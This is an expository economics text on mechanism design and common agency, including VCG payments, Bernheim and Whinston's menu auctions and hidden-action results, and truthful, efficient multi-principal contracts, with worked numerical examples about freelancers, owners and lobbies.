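If bidders must commit before they act or learn anything, each bidder's fee can rise to 7.5 minus the cost of that bidder's effort. The seller then collects the entire expected welfare. But the bidders must be able to pay these fees even when the object proves worthless, so limited wealth can rule out the scheme, just as it can prevent an agent from buying a project.

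### Shared information and broken promises

Pure VCG is not generally truthful if one participant's information affects what the decision is worth to others. Suppose two companies bid for an oil field and each has its own survey. The losing company receives the value of the field to the winner, which the designer calculates from both surveys. A company that expects to lose can therefore receive more by exaggerating how much oil it found. Other schemes can sometimes restore truthful reports and efficient decisions, but if actions are rich, only pure VCG induces efficient effort. Matsushima and Noda point out that it is therefore usually impossible to have truthful reports, efficient decisions and efficient effort together. Bergemann and Välimäki had already found this conflict for spending on information. One way to avoid it is to base payments on the values that people actually experience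 after the decision, if a contract can include them.

Reports can also become untruthful if people take hidden actions that change how they value the scheme's possible outcomes. Koch (2020), in *Implementation with ex post hidden actions*, shows that this can happen in auctions for the right to enter a market, and that VCG payments then do not necessarily induce truthful reports.

All these results also assume that the designer keeps to the announced payments. After people have acted, the designer would prefer Clarke's payments because they raise more revenue. People who expect this change will choose their effort as if Clarke's payments already applied, which restores the incentive to weaken rivals. Dworczak and Muir (2023), in *A mechanism-design approach to property rights*, study a related hold-up problem, in which an agent invests before a principal chooses the terms of trade. They propose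 giving the agent a menu of rights in advance, which determines what the agent can fall back on if the principal offers poor terms.

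## Several principals who each offer their own contract

In the schemes above, one designer sets everyone's payments. But when a freelancer has several clients, each client writes its own contract. Economists call this *common agency*. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) describes two ways it can arise. Several parties may choose to hire the same agent, as manufacturers do when they sell through one broker. Or the agent may already have the power to make a decision that others try to influence, as state and federal governments do when they tax the same firm.

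Having several principals creates two difficulties. If careful work benefits all of a freelancer's clients, each client would like the others to pay for it. If the clients want different things, they may offer money for incompatible actions. Bernheim and Whinston published two papers on these problems in 1986, one about actions that everyone can see and one about hidden actions. In both, the principals know what each result is worth to the others, so nobody has to report anything.

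### Offers for visible actions

Suppose two clients, A and B, want a freelancer's time next week. Each could use the early half of the week, the late half or all of it. The freelancer does not care who gets which half. The values in the table come from an example in *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) about an object that a seller can divide in two.

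| | Early half | Late half | Whole week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to A | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| Value to B | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| A's truthful offer | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| B's truthful offer | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The efficient plan gives A the early half and B the late half, for a total value of 12. Each client names a price for each option, the freelancer chooses the plan that pays most, and each client pays what it offered for the option it gets.

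The outcome can be inefficient. Suppose both clients offer 7 for the whole week and nothing for either half, and the freelancer works all week for A. Total value is only 8, but neither client can gain by changing only its own offers. If A wanted only the early half, it would still have to pay 7 to beat B's offer for the whole week, because B offers nothing for the late half. B is in the same position.

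Bernheim and Whinston call a client's offers *truthful* if the client would gain the same amount from every option, except where this would require a negative offer. (The word had a different meaning for reports, since here the client does not reveal its full value.) In the last two rows of the table, A subtracts 5 from each of its values and B subtracts 4. The efficient plan then pays the freelancer $1 + 2 = 3$, and so does working all week for either client. If a client offered any less for its half, the freelancer would work all week for the other client.

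An equilibrium with truthful offers is always efficient. Let $v_i(d)$ be the value of action $d$ to principal $i$, and let $n_i$ be what principal $i$ gains in the equilibrium. A truthful offer for $d$ is $v_i(d) - n_i$, or zero if that is negative. For every action, the agent's total pay minus the cost $c(d)$ is therefore at least

$$\sum_i v_i(d) - c(d) - \sum_i n_i,$$

and for the action the agent chooses it is exactly this amount. If some other action had higher total welfare, the agent would earn more by choosing it.

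The principals have some reason to make truthful offers, because whatever the others do, at least one of a principal's best responses is truthful. A principal can turn any best response into a truthful one by keeping the offer for the action it leads to and making the other offers truthful. If the agent then switches to another action, the principal gains just as much from that one. Other best responses may still not be truthful, such as offering only for the whole week.

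A stronger reason applies if the principals can talk to one another. Bernheim and Whinston prove that, in a truthful equilibrium, no group of principals can all gain from a joint change of plan that the group would have no reason to break afterwards. They also prove that every other equilibrium with this property gives the principals the same gains as some truthful one. In the inefficient equilibrium above, A gains 1 and B gains nothing. Both would prefer the truthful equilibrium, where A gains 5 and B gains 4.

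In this example, Clarke's rule would also set payments of 1 and 2. A would pay 1 because its presence lowers B's value from 7 to 6, and B would pay 2 because its presence lowers A's from 8 to 6. The payments always match when there are two principals and the agent has no preferences among the actions. The agent therefore earns more when the principals' wishes conflict more. If A had no use for the late half and B had none for the early half, the freelancer would earn nothing from truthful offers.

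"Efficient" here means efficient for the principals and the agent only. Bernheim and Whinston give the example of competing firms that hire the same sales agent. If each firm pays a commission equal to its profit on a sale, its offers are truthful, and the agent chooses the marketing that maximizes the firms' joint profit. The firms collude on marketing without making an agreement, which may harm their customers.

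### The cost of inducing a hidden action

In *Common Agency*, $J$ risk-neutral principals see only the outcome $x$. Principal $i$ values the outcome at $q_i(x)$ and pays $s_i(x)$, which may be negative. The agent cares only about total pay, $s(x)$.

Whichever action the agent takes in equilibrium, Bernheim and Whinston prove that the separate contracts add up to the cheapest contract that induces it. Let $s_{-i}(x)$ be what the other principals pay. Since $s_i = s - s_{-i}$, principal $i$'s average gain is

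$$E[\,q_i(x) + s_{-i}(x) - s(x)\mid a\,].$$

The principal can thus act as if it took back everything the others had offered and then chose the whole contract itself. If a cheaper total contract induced the same action, any principal could switch to it and keep the entire saving.

This result does not imply that the principals choose the right action. Suppose two owners share a machine, and each values a good year at 10 more than a bad one. The repairer is the risk-averse one from the first example, who takes care if paid 30.25 after a good year and 12.25 after a bad one, and accepts a flat 16 without care. Care is worth 10 on average to the two owners together and costs them 9.75 more on average than the flat payment, so they would pay for it if they acted as one.

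Now suppose each owner pays half of that contract, 15.125 after a good year and 6.125 after a bad one. One of them could instead pay 0.875 after a good year and 9.875 after a bad one. The repairer would then get 16 in either case and stop taking care. This owner's average payment would fall by 5.25, from 12.875 to 7.625, while the loss of care would cost the owner only 5.

The owner gains because only one of the two savings is shared. Under the original contract, a careless repairer would earn 16.75 on average, 9 less than a careful one, so each owner would save 4.5. But a careless repairer is also willing to work for a flat 16, and the owner who removes the risk keeps all of this further saving of 0.75.

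With $J$ owners, the saving is $9/J + 0.75$ for an owner with an equal share. Care can therefore be an equilibrium only if a good year is worth at least $18 + 1.5J$ to the owners together. The threshold is 19.5 for one owner, 21 for two and 25.5 for five.

Even above this threshold, the owners may not pay for care. If each of two equal owners pays half of the flat 16, an owner who wants care must pay the whole extra cost of 9.75 but gets only half of the benefit. Carelessness therefore also remains an equilibrium until a good year is worth 39 to the two owners together.

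### When separate contracts lead to the right effort

The general condition comes from adding up all the principals' problems. Let $q(x)$ be the total value of the outcome and $s^0(x)$ the total contract in equilibrium. Apart from the requirement that the principals want the agent to take part at all, an action and a contract $s^0$ form an equilibrium exactly when they maximize

$$E[\,q(x) - s(x)\mid a\,] + (J-1)\,E[\,s^0(x) - s(x)\mid a\,]$$

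over all contracts $s$ and the actions they induce. The left-hand term is the principals' joint profit, which is all they would consider if they cooperated. The other term represents the temptation to undo what the others have offered.

Bernheim and Whinston show that the cooperative contract maximizes both terms in three cases:

- the agent is risk-neutral,
- the agent does not care which action to take,
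- the agent's favorite action is also the best one for the principals jointly, so a flat wage is enough.

The cooperative result is then a *strong equilibrium*, meaning that no group of principals can gain by jointly changing their contracts, and every strong equilibrium leads to that result. These are also the cases in which hidden effort would cost cooperating principals nothing.

In the other cases, separate contracts do not even reach the second best, provided that the agent's choice changes smoothly with pay. The paper's abstract omits this condition and states the result as an "if and only if", but the result can fail when the agent has only a few possible actions. The two owners, for example, can sustain care when a good year is worth 21 or more, although hidden effort still costs them 0.75.

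The agent usually works too little. Suppose inducing more effort requires steeper pay, with the largest increases after outcomes that already pay well. Bernheim and Whinston prove that the principals' joint profit would then rise if the agent worked slightly harder than in equilibrium. Each principal compares the full extra cost of more effort with only $1/J$ of the gain.

Principals who want different outcomes still each count the same share of the gain, because they in effect pay each other through the freelancer. Suppose one outcome is worth 10 to client A and nothing to client B, while another is worth 6 to B and nothing to A. In the equilibrium that Bernheim and Whinston construct, apart from fixed fees, A pays half of the freelancer's total pay plus 5 after the first outcome, and half minus 3 after the second. B pays half minus 5 after the first and half plus 3 after the second. A's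 net gain equals B's after either outcome, so both want the same action.

When several principals each offer a contract, efficient effort can require the agent to pay one of them, which limited liability forbids. Lefebvre and Martimort (2023) study interest groups lobbying a policy-maker whose hidden effort makes a reform more likely. With unrestricted payments, lobbying leads to the efficient effort, but the policy-maker has to pay any group that the reform hurts. If payments cannot be negative, the groups have to leave the policy-maker a rent to induce effort, their offers no longer reflect what the reform is worth to them, and the only equilibrium is inefficient.

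Bernheim and Whinston suggest hiring a risk-neutral intermediary. The principals make their separate offers to the intermediary, who then offers the agent a single contract. Because the intermediary is risk-neutral, an equilibrium exists with the same effort as if the principals had cooperated. The two owners could use this arrangement to get the repairer to take care when a good year is worth 20. But they must not be able to deal with the repairer directly, or each could again undo the other's incentives.

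### How much principals can lose by paying their bids

Alon and colleagues call a contract *first-price* if each principal bids an amount for each outcome and pays its bid when that outcome occurs. They measure the possible loss with two examples.

In one example with 12 clients, a freelancer can do one of three jobs. The shared job costs the freelancer nothing and is worth 1 to each of ten clients. The second job costs 0.1 and is worth 1.1 to the eleventh client, and the third costs 0.2 and is worth 1.2 to the twelfth. The eleventh and twelfth clients bid their full values, and the other ten bid nothing. The freelancer would earn 1 after costs from either the second or the third job. Alon and colleagues assume that such ties go to the costlier action, so the freelancer chooses the third job. Total welfare is 1, although the shared job would give 10.

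No client can gain by changing its bid alone:

- One of the ten would have to bid more than 1 to get the shared job done, which is more than the job is worth to that client.
- The eleventh client could win only by bidding more than 1.1.
- The twelfth client would lose the job with a lower bid. It gains nothing now, and would gain nothing then.

With $n$ clients, welfare is 1 in this equilibrium but could be $n - 2$, so the share of possible welfare that the clients obtain falls toward zero as $n$ grows.

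This loss comes from the ten clients' failure to coordinate, not from hidden effort, since each job leads to its own outcome with certainty. If each client bid slightly more than 0.1, the freelancer would do the shared job. Their bids of zero are not truthful in Bernheim and Whinston's sense, because each client would gain 1 from the shared job and gains nothing from the third. The example shows how bad an equilibrium can be, but not that principals who talk to one another would reach it.

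The other example has a single principal and hidden effort, so coordination cannot be the problem. In a version with three levels of effort, the chance of success is 0.01, 0.1 or 1, and effort costs the agent 0, 8.2 or 97.4. Success is worth 103 to the principal and failure 3. The principal may not bid below 3 for either outcome. Welfare is 4 with the lowest effort, 4.8 with the middle one and 5.6 with the highest.

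If the principal bids 3 for both outcomes, the agent chooses the lowest effort, and the principal keeps $0.01 \times 100 = 1$ on average. To induce the highest effort, the bid for success must exceed the bid for failure by about 99.11, or the agent would prefer the middle level. That leaves the principal 0.89. The middle level requires a difference of about 91.11 and also leaves 0.89. The principal therefore does best to bid the minimum, and this is the only equilibrium.

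As in the earlier examples with limited liability, the agent's rent makes efficient effort unattractive to the principal. Alon and colleagues extend the example to $q$ levels of effort, with a minimum bid of $q$. Equilibrium welfare is then $q + 1$, while nearly $2q$ is possible, so for large $q$ even the best equilibrium achieves only slightly more than half of the possible welfare.

They did not know whether the best equilibrium could be worse than that. It can be if the minimum bid is zero. If failure were worth nothing and success 100, the principal would bid zero and welfare would be 1, although 2.6 is possible. With more levels of effort, the share of possible welfare achieved would fall toward zero.

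### Several agents as well as several principals

When actions are visible and there is only one agent, an efficient equilibrium always exists. Prat and Rustichini (2001), in *Games Played through Agents*, found that one may not exist when there are several agents. In their model, each principal offers each agent a nonnegative payment for each action that agent might take, and each agent cares only about their own action and pay. The article appeared in *Econometrica* in 2003, and experimenters have since run the game in the laboratory.

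Suppose a reform needs the approval of two officials, who care only about money. One lobby gains 3 if the reform passes, and another gains 2 if it fails, so passing it is efficient. But the opposing lobby needs to win over only one official, and the reformers can prevent this only by paying each official at least 2. That would cost them 4, which is more than the 3 they gain from the reform.

The opponents cannot secure a win with definite offers either, because they would spend at most 2 in total and the reformers could outbid them on both officials for slightly more. So there is no equilibrium in which both lobbies make definite offers. In one equilibrium with random offers that Prat and Rustichini describe, the reformers offer both officials the same amount, up to 1.5, and the opponents make an offer to one official, chosen by a coin toss. The reform then passes only about 46% of the time.

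If each agent has two possible actions and cares only about money, every equilibrium with definite offers is efficient. Prat and Rustichini derive the exact condition for such an equilibrium to exist from Farkas's lemma, which is also used to prove the implementability theorem. The condition involves weights on the changes that each principal might want from the efficient result. For each agent, the total weight on changes in which that agent switches actions must be the same for every principal. An equilibrium with definite offers exists exactly when no such weights make the weighted sum of the principals' gains from the changes positive.

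The reform game fails this test. The failure shows up with weight 1 on each of three changes: the reformers lose both officials, the opponents win over only the first official, and the opponents win over only the second. Each official then switches with weight 1 for both lobbies. The reformers lose 3 and the opponents gain $2 + 2 = 4$, so the sum is 1. The game would pass if blocking the reform were worth no more than 1.5 to the opponents.

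An efficient equilibrium also exists if agents can vary their actions continuously and each further step adds no more to anyone's payoff than the one before. Sellers who offer separate supply contracts to several buyers meet this condition if the cost of an extra unit never falls as output grows and the buyers do not affect one another. Economies of scale can violate the condition, because one seller may need all the buyers while a rival needs only one.

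### Payments that depend on the other principals' offers

The reformers have to pay for their deterrent even if the opponents never make an offer. Suppose they instead promise each official to match any offer from the opponents, up to 2, and officials who receive equal offers approve the reform. The opponents would have to pay more than 2 to win over an official, and blocking the reform is worth only 2 to them, so they offer nothing. The reformers then pay nothing, the reform passes, and neither lobby can do better.

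Lavi and Shamash (2022), in *Principal-agent VCG contracts*, study payments of this general kind in Prat and Rustichini's model. In a *VCG contract*, what a principal pays an agent depends on all the principals' offers, not just its own. Alon and colleagues compare such payments to the price-match guarantees that some sellers give. Szentes (2009), in *Contractible Contracts in Common Agency Problems*, earlier studied contracts that depend on other principals' contracts. Han and Leal (2024) let payments depend on messages from the agents, who can report that a principal has departed from the expected offer.

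Lavi and Shamash prove that every game with an efficient equilibrium in definite offers under ordinary contracts also has one under VCG contracts, and that some games have one only under VCG contracts. But VCG contracts can also have inefficient equilibria, and for any given number of principals, the largest possible welfare loss in an equilibrium with definite offers is the same under both kinds of contract. Lavi and Shamash assume that the principals can see what the agents do, an assumption that Alon and colleagues later dropped.

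## Contracts that make several principals truthful and the agent efficient

A freelancer's clients may not know what a job is worth to one another, and they usually can't see how hard the freelancer works. Groves payments solve the problem of private values when a group can carry out the efficient decision itself. When the action is hidden, only the agent can carry it out, so the payments must also make the agent want to choose the efficient action. Alon and colleagues designed what they call incomplete-information VCG contracts, which solve both problems. They circulated a working paper in 2021 and published the final version in *Operations Research* in 2024.

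These contracts build on Holmström's theorem about Groves payments. They do not rely on the informativeness principle, which concerns the cost of inducing an action rather than the honesty of reports.

### The game

A platform that connects clients with freelancers announces a payment rule. Each client, or principal, $i$ values each outcome $x$ at $v_i(x) \ge 0$ and reports a valuation $r_i$, which may differ from $v_i$. The agent sees the reports and chooses a hidden action $a$, which costs the agent $c(a)$ and determines the probabilities of the outcomes. Once everyone has seen the outcome, principal $i$ pays the agent $s_i(r,x)$, which can depend on all the reports $r$ and the outcome.

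Everyone is risk-neutral. Principal $i$ maximizes the expected value of $v_i(x) - s_i(r,x)$, and the agent maximizes expected total pay minus the cost of the action. Everyone knows the possible actions, their costs and outcome probabilities, and each principal's domain $V_i$, the convex set of valuations it might have, but only principal $i$ knows its true valuation. There are finitely many actions and outcomes, and at least one action costs the agent nothing.

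According to the reports, the total welfare from an action is

$$W(a,r) = \sum_i E[r_i(x)\mid a] - c(a).$$

Let $a^*(r)$ be the action that maximizes it. We want the agent to choose $a^*(r)$ whatever the reports are, and every principal to do best by reporting honestly whatever the others report.

Suppose a freelancer succeeds half the time without effort and always succeeds with effort, which costs 1. Success is worth 3 to client A and 1 to client B, and failure is worth nothing to either. Total welfare is $4 - 1 = 3$ with effort and 2 without, so effort is efficient. In this setup, effort is efficient whenever the clients' values for success add up to more than 2.

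### Two properties and the proof of truthfulness

Write $W_{-i}(a)$ for the reported welfare of everyone except principal $i$, that is, the other principals' average value minus the agent's cost. Two properties define an incomplete-information VCG contract:

1. For all reports $r$, the agent does best by choosing $a^*(r)$.
2. Principal $i$'s average payment under that action is $h_i(r_{-i}) - W_{-i}(a^*(r))$, where $h_i$ depends only on the other principals' reports.

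These are Groves payments with the agent's cost included in the welfare of the others. Here $h_i$ is a charge, whereas in the earlier formula the participant received it.

The proof of truthfulness is the same as for Groves payments. A principal with the true valuation $v_i$ that reports $r_i$ gets, on average,

$$E[v_i(x)\mid a^*(r)] + W_{-i}(a^*(r)) - h_i(r_{-i}).$$

The first two terms add up to total welfare, which an honest report maximizes, and the report cannot change the last term.

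In the example, the others' welfare from A's point of view is $1 - 1 = 0$ if the freelancer works and 0.5 if not, so A pays 0.5 more on average for work than for shirking. Work raises the probability of success by 0.5, so A wants the freelancer to work exactly when success is worth more than 1 to A. Since B's value is 1, this is also when work is efficient.

B pays 0.5 *less* for work than for shirking, because work raises the welfare of A and the freelancer by 0.5. B would therefore want the freelancer to work even if success were worth nothing to B. This is also efficient, because A's value alone exceeds 2.

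### Why no other contracts are truthful and efficient

Suppose that a contract is truthful and always leads the agent to the efficient action. We want to show that it has the second property as well. Define

$$h_i(r) = E[s_i(r,x)\mid a^*(r)] + W_{-i}(a^*(r)).$$

This is only a definition, so for now $h_i$ may depend on principal $i$'s own report. Holmström's lemma rules this out.

For each principal, the agent's action takes the place of the group's decision. The principal's value for an action is the expected value of the outcomes given that action, $E[v_i(x)\mid a]$. If one valuation is halfway between two others, its expected value under every action is also halfway between theirs, so random outcomes preserve the straight lines between valuations that Holmström's proof for convex domains relies on.

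Fix the other principals' reports, and take any two valuations $v$ and $v'$ in $V_i$. Because the domain is convex, it contains the whole line between them, $(1-y)v + yv'$ for $y$ from 0 to 1. Let $y$ be the principal's true position on this line and $m$ the position it reports. As before, let $f(m,y)$ be the total welfare from the action that report $m$ leads to, using the true valuation at $y$, and let $g(m)$ be the value of $-h_i$ after report $m$. The lemma needs three facts:

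- For every $y$, the report $m = y$ maximizes $f(m,y)$, because honesty leads to the efficient action.
- The same report maximizes $f(m,y) + g(m)$. This sum is the principal's average payoff, and the contract is truthful.
- When only the truth changes, $f$ changes at the rate $E[v'(x) - v(x)\mid a]$, where $a$ is the action that report $m$ leads to. With finitely many actions, this rate has an upper limit.

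By the lemma, $g$ is constant, so $h_i$ is the same at $v$ and $v'$. Since $v$ and $v'$ were arbitrary valuations in the domain, $h_i$ cannot depend on the principal's own report. Every truthful and efficient contract is therefore an incomplete-information VCG contract.

### What each principal pays after each outcome

The second property fixes only average payments, but a contract has to specify a payment for every outcome. Alon and colleagues prove that the payments must have the form

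$$s_i(r,x) = \underbrace{h_i(r_{-i}) - W_{-i}(a^*(r))}_{\text{average payment}} \;+\; \underbrace{\beta_i(x) - E[\beta_i(x)\mid a^*(r)]}_{\text{incentive part}}.$$

The incentive part averages zero if the agent takes the efficient action. The numbers $\beta_i(x)$ can be different for each set of reports.

The agent chooses after seeing the reports, so every term in the formula except $\beta_i(x)is already fixed. The agent cares only about total pay, not how the principals divide it, and so acts as if paid $\sum_i \beta_i(x)$. This sum must be one of the lists of payments that make the efficient action the agent's best choice.

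This set is never empty. If each $\beta_i$ is the principal's reported valuation, the agent's total pay rises and falls with the reported value of the outcome, so the agent maximizes total welfare as if they had bought the project. Alon and colleagues conclude that every common agency setting has a truthful and efficient contract.

The natural choice of $h_i$ is Clarke's, the highest welfare the others could have had without principal $i$. In the example, B and the freelancer could have had 0.5 without A if the freelancer shirked, so A pays $0.5 - 0 = 0.5$ on average. Without B, A and the freelancer could have had 2, which is also what they get with B, so B pays nothing on average. If the incentive parts use the reported valuations, the payments are as follows.

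| | A pays | B pays | Freelancer's total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Failure | −2.50 | −1 | −3.50 |

The freelancer chooses to work, since working gives them $0.5 - 1 = -0.5$ on average and shirking gives $-1.5$. But they lose money even when they make the efficient choice, and they would have to pay the clients 3.50 after a failure.

Both clients are willing to take part under Clarke's rule because a principal's average payoff is the amount by which its presence raises total welfare, which is never negative. The agent covers the shortfall, as an outside funder had to when Clarke's payments were less than the cost of the playground.

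### Limited liability against willing participation

Raising the charges $h_i$ until no payment is negative would make some principals refuse to take part. Alon and colleagues prove that in some settings, even with only one principal, no truthful and efficient contract satisfies both limited liability and every principal's participation constraint.

Suppose the same freelancer has a single client, who values failure at nothing and may value success at any amount from zero up. Then $h$ is a single number, because there are no other reports for it to depend on. Suppose first that success is worth 10 to the client. Work is efficient, and the others' welfare is the freelancer's cost, $-1$, so the average payment is $h + 1$. Because work always succeeds, this is also the payment after a success. As in the earlier example with the same probabilities and cost, limited liability means that this payment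 must be at least 2 for the freelancer to prefer work, so $h$ is at least 1.

Now suppose that the client places no value on the freelancer's work. The efficient action is to shirk, which costs the freelancer nothing, so the client's average payment is $h$. The client will take part only if $h$ is at most 0, which contradicts the requirement that $h$ be at least 1.

A client that values success at 10 would pay the 2. The conflict arises because keeping the client honest requires that it pay exactly 1 more for work than for shirking, so that it asks for work when its gain exceeds the freelancer's cost. But with limited liability, getting the freelancer to work takes 2, of which 1 is rent. The client can pay this rent and still face a difference of 1 only if it also pays 1 when the freelancer shirks.

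Without luck, this conflict could not arise with a single principal, because the outcome would reveal the action and the principal could pay the agent's cost for the efficient outcome and nothing for any other. With several principals, it can arise even without luck. In the playground example, no Groves payments that both residents would accept always cover the cost. Alon and colleagues relate the case of several principals to a theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite, which says that two parties with private values cannot always trade efficiently without outside money. That theorem depends on both parties having private information, whereas the argument about the freelancer holds when only one does.

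### Testing whether both properties can hold

The conflict does not arise in every setting. One can check whether it does by comparing the most the principals are willing to pay with the least the agent will work for.

An honest principal's average payoff is the highest total welfare given its valuation, minus $h_i$. For every principal in the domain to be willing to take part, $h_i$ can be no higher than this welfare when principal $i$ has the least valuable valuation in $V_i$. The highest average payment that the contract can demand from principal $i$ is therefore

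$$M_i(r) = \min_{v \in V_i}\, \max_a\, W(a,(v,r_{-i})) \;-\; W_{-i}(a^*(r)).$$

Let $k_a$ be the lowest average total payment that induces action $a$ under limited liability. A contract with both properties exists if and only if

$$k_{a^*(r)} \;\le\; \sum_i M_i(r) \quad \text{for all reports } r.$$

The condition is clearly necessary. To see that it is enough, set every $h_i$ to its upper limit, and let $w(x)$ be the cheapest payments that induce the efficient action. Give each principal a share $\sigma_i$ of these payments, so that the shares add up to 1 and no principal's share costs more than $M_i(r)$ on average. Such shares exist because the limits add up to at least $k$. Principal $i$ then pays

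$$s_i(r,x) = \left[M_i(r) - \sigma_i k_{a^*(r)}\right] + \sigma_i\, w(x).$$

Neither part can be negative, and the average is exactly $M_i(r)$.

If success could be worth nothing to either client, A or B, the limits are 0.5 and 0 when A reports 3 and B reports 1. These total 0.5, but work requires a total of 2, so the setting fails the test. Letting one client receive money would not help as long as the freelancer's total pay is never negative, because the test already compares totals.

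A single client can pass if both success and failure are worth something to it. Suppose each is worth at least 1. The lowest possible valuation is then 1 for each outcome, so total welfare is at least 1 and $h$ can be 1. If success is worth over 2 more than failure, the client pays 2 after a success and nothing after a failure, and the freelancer works. Otherwise the client pays a flat 1 and the freelancer shirks. The client accepts even the flat payment because a failure is worth at least 1 to it.

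### The two algorithms

Alon and colleagues turn the test into two algorithms that run in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Both use linear programming and apply when each domain can be described by a reasonably short list of linear inequalities.

The payment algorithm takes the reports and the outcome as input. It solves one linear program for each principal to find $M_i(r)$, another to find the cheapest payments that induce the efficient action, and a last one to find the shares. It then calculates what everyone owes. It doesn't write out the whole contract, which would need an entry for every possible combination of reports.

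The other algorithm decides in advance whether a setting passes the test. There are usually infinitely many possible reports, but $k$ depends on them only through the action. The algorithm therefore only needs to check the worst case for each action, which is, among the reports that make the action efficient, those with the smallest total of the $M_i$. Each $M_i$ is itself a minimum, so one linear program can search over the reports and the least valuable valuations at once.

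The payment algorithm in the working paper can charge more than necessary. If success and failure were each worth at least 5 to the single client, it would charge 6 after a success and 4 after a failure, although payments of 2 and 0 would also work. The formulas set each $h_i$ to the upper limit, even though the paper says this approach charges principals only the minimum needed to motivate the agent. A platform that wanted to favor the clients could lower the charges.

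Alon and colleagues found two settings in which first-price bids can be inefficient, and both pass the test. In the one with 12 clients, when the clients report honestly, the freelancer does the shared job, nobody pays anything, and total welfare is 10 instead of 1.

In the other, with one principal and three levels of effort, the contract pays about 100.40 after a success and 1.29 after a failure. The agent chooses the highest effort, and welfare rises from 4 to 5.6. The agent still gets 3 after costs, and the principal's gain rises from 1 to 2.6. Part of this improvement comes from a change in the rules, because under the previous rules the principal paid its own bid and had to bid at least 3 for a failure.

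### A variant that protects only the agent

Contracts with Clarke's charges always satisfy the participation constraint but may violate limited liability. Alon and colleagues also describe *weighted* contracts, which always satisfy limited liability but may charge principals more than they are willing to pay.

The idea is to calculate each principal's payment from a stand-in for its valuation, which uses only the other principals' reports. To construct the stand-ins, first subtract from each reported valuation its own lowest value, so that the worst outcome counts as zero. Principal $i$'s stand-in $\hat r_i$ is then a weighted sum of the others' adjusted valuations, with weights chosen so that each principal's valuation is used exactly once in total. The payment is

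$$s_i(r,x) = \max_a W(a,(\hat r_i, r_{-i})) - W(a^*(r),(\hat r_i, r_{-i})) + \hat r_i(x).$$

The first term is at least as large as the second, and $\hat r_i(x)$ is never negative, so no payment is negative. The stand-ins add up to the principals' total reported value minus a constant. The agent's pay therefore rises with total value, and the agent takes the efficient action.

With two clients, each one's stand-in is the other's adjusted valuation. Suppose A values failure at 3 and success at 5, while B values failure at 4 and success at 5.50. After a success, A pays 1.50, which is B's gain from success, and B pays 2, which is A's gain. Neither pays after a failure. The freelancer gets 2.50 after costs by working and 1.75 by shirking, and each client is left with 3.50 after a success.

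This works because the clients are similar. If success were worth 3 to A and nothing to B, and failure were worth nothing to either, B would have to pay 3 for a success it did not value. Alon and colleagues prove that all principals are willing to take part if and only if replacing any principal's valuation with its stand-in never raises the highest possible welfare. Some choice of weights always satisfies this condition if every value lies between some positive number and twice that number. Once the lowest values are subtracted, no stand-in is worth more than the valuation it replaces.

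### What the platform must know and enforce

The contracts need a platform that can impose them. The participation constraint compares taking part with getting nothing, but a principal might prefer to deal with the agent directly. In the setting with three levels of effort, a principal free to choose its own contract would pay nothing, accept the lowest effort and gain 4 on average, compared with 2.6 under the efficient contract. Alon and colleagues point out that online labor markets already control how clients pay freelancers. According to a16z crypto's talk announcement, *Algorithmic contract theory and contractible contracts*, Ron Lavi, one of the paper's four authors, has also suggested exploring the connection to smart contracts, which are programs that carry out payments automatically.

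Each principal does best by telling the truth when acting alone, but a group may gain by lying together. With Clarke's charges, A and B could each claim that success was worth 10. Each would then seem to value the work enough to pay for it alone, so neither would owe anything, and A would save 0.50 at the freelancer's expense.

Risk neutrality matters because the second property determines only averages. A principal that is willing to take part based on its average payoff may sometimes pay more than the outcome is worth to it, and a risk-averse principal might distort its report or stay out. Risk aversion in the agent is a deeper problem, because the payments that make an efficient action best for a risk-neutral agent would impose costly risk on a risk-averse one, and some first-best actions would not be implementable at all, as in Sekiguchi's example.

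The platform must also know the probabilities of the outcomes under each action. Suppose it uses Clarke's charges, with the reported valuations in the incentive parts, and believes that work succeeds nine times in ten, when it actually always succeeds. If a client overstates its value for failure by 10 and this does not change the freelancer's action, the client pays 1 less after a success and 9 more after a failure. These changes average to zero under the platform's probabilities. But work never fails, so the client saves 1 by lying when the freelancer works.

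*Robust Contracts in Common Agency* (Marku, Ocampo and Tondji, 2022) studies principals who have no private valuations, know only some of the agent's possible actions, and judge each contract by the worst that could happen. It is optimal for each principal to tie her own gain to the agent's total pay in a fixed proportion. In equilibrium, everyone then receives a share of total output, apart from fixed payments. Without limited liability, the principals sell their projects to the agent and the result is efficient. With limited liability, meaning that the agent's total pay cannot be negative, competing principals leave the agent a smaller share than colluding ones would, and total welfare is lower. The inefficiency here therefore comes from limited liability, since ignorance of the agent's options does not alone rule out efficient effort.

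Zuo (2026), in *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts*, assumes that principals know the average result of each level of effort but not the probabilities behind it. Linear contracts, which have a fixed part and a constant rate per unit of output, can then replace any set of contracts without making any principal's worst case worse. Zuo also calculates an equilibrium in linear contracts. If the benefits are proportional to effort and the cost is proportional to its square, $n$ principals induce only $1/(n+1)$ of the efficient effort.

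### Pooling outcomes to reduce the agent's rent

With a single principal, limited liability and participation conflict because of the agent's rent, which better information about effort can reduce. Principals who hire the same agent for separate projects can get such information from one another.

Suppose one agent looks after several machines, each with a different owner. Each machine succeeds half the time if the agent makes no effort on it, and always if the agent makes an effort, which costs 1. An owner who acts alone has to pay 2 after a success. Two owners can instead pay a total of 2.67 only if both machines succeed. An agent who works on both then keeps 0.67 after the cost of effort. Shirking on both also brings in 0.67 on average, and shirking on one leaves only 0.33, so the agent is willing to work on both. Each owner now pays 1.33 instead of 2. With four owners the payment falls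 to 1.07 each, close to the cost of effort.

Bhaskar, Pyne and Saxena (2026) prove in *Contracts with Cooperating Principals* that, as the number of identical principals grows, they can keep nearly all of the total welfare in any setting, even if no single outcome proves that the agent shirked. With many projects, the principals can infer fairly accurately what the agent did from the overall pattern of outcomes. Two identical principals can sometimes multiply their profit by almost the number of actions the agent has on each project, and no number of principals can do better.

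For identical principals with small projects, an algorithm can find the best joint contract in time polynomial in the number of principals. If the projects differ, the problem is NP-hard even when each project has three actions and three outcomes, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P equals NP.

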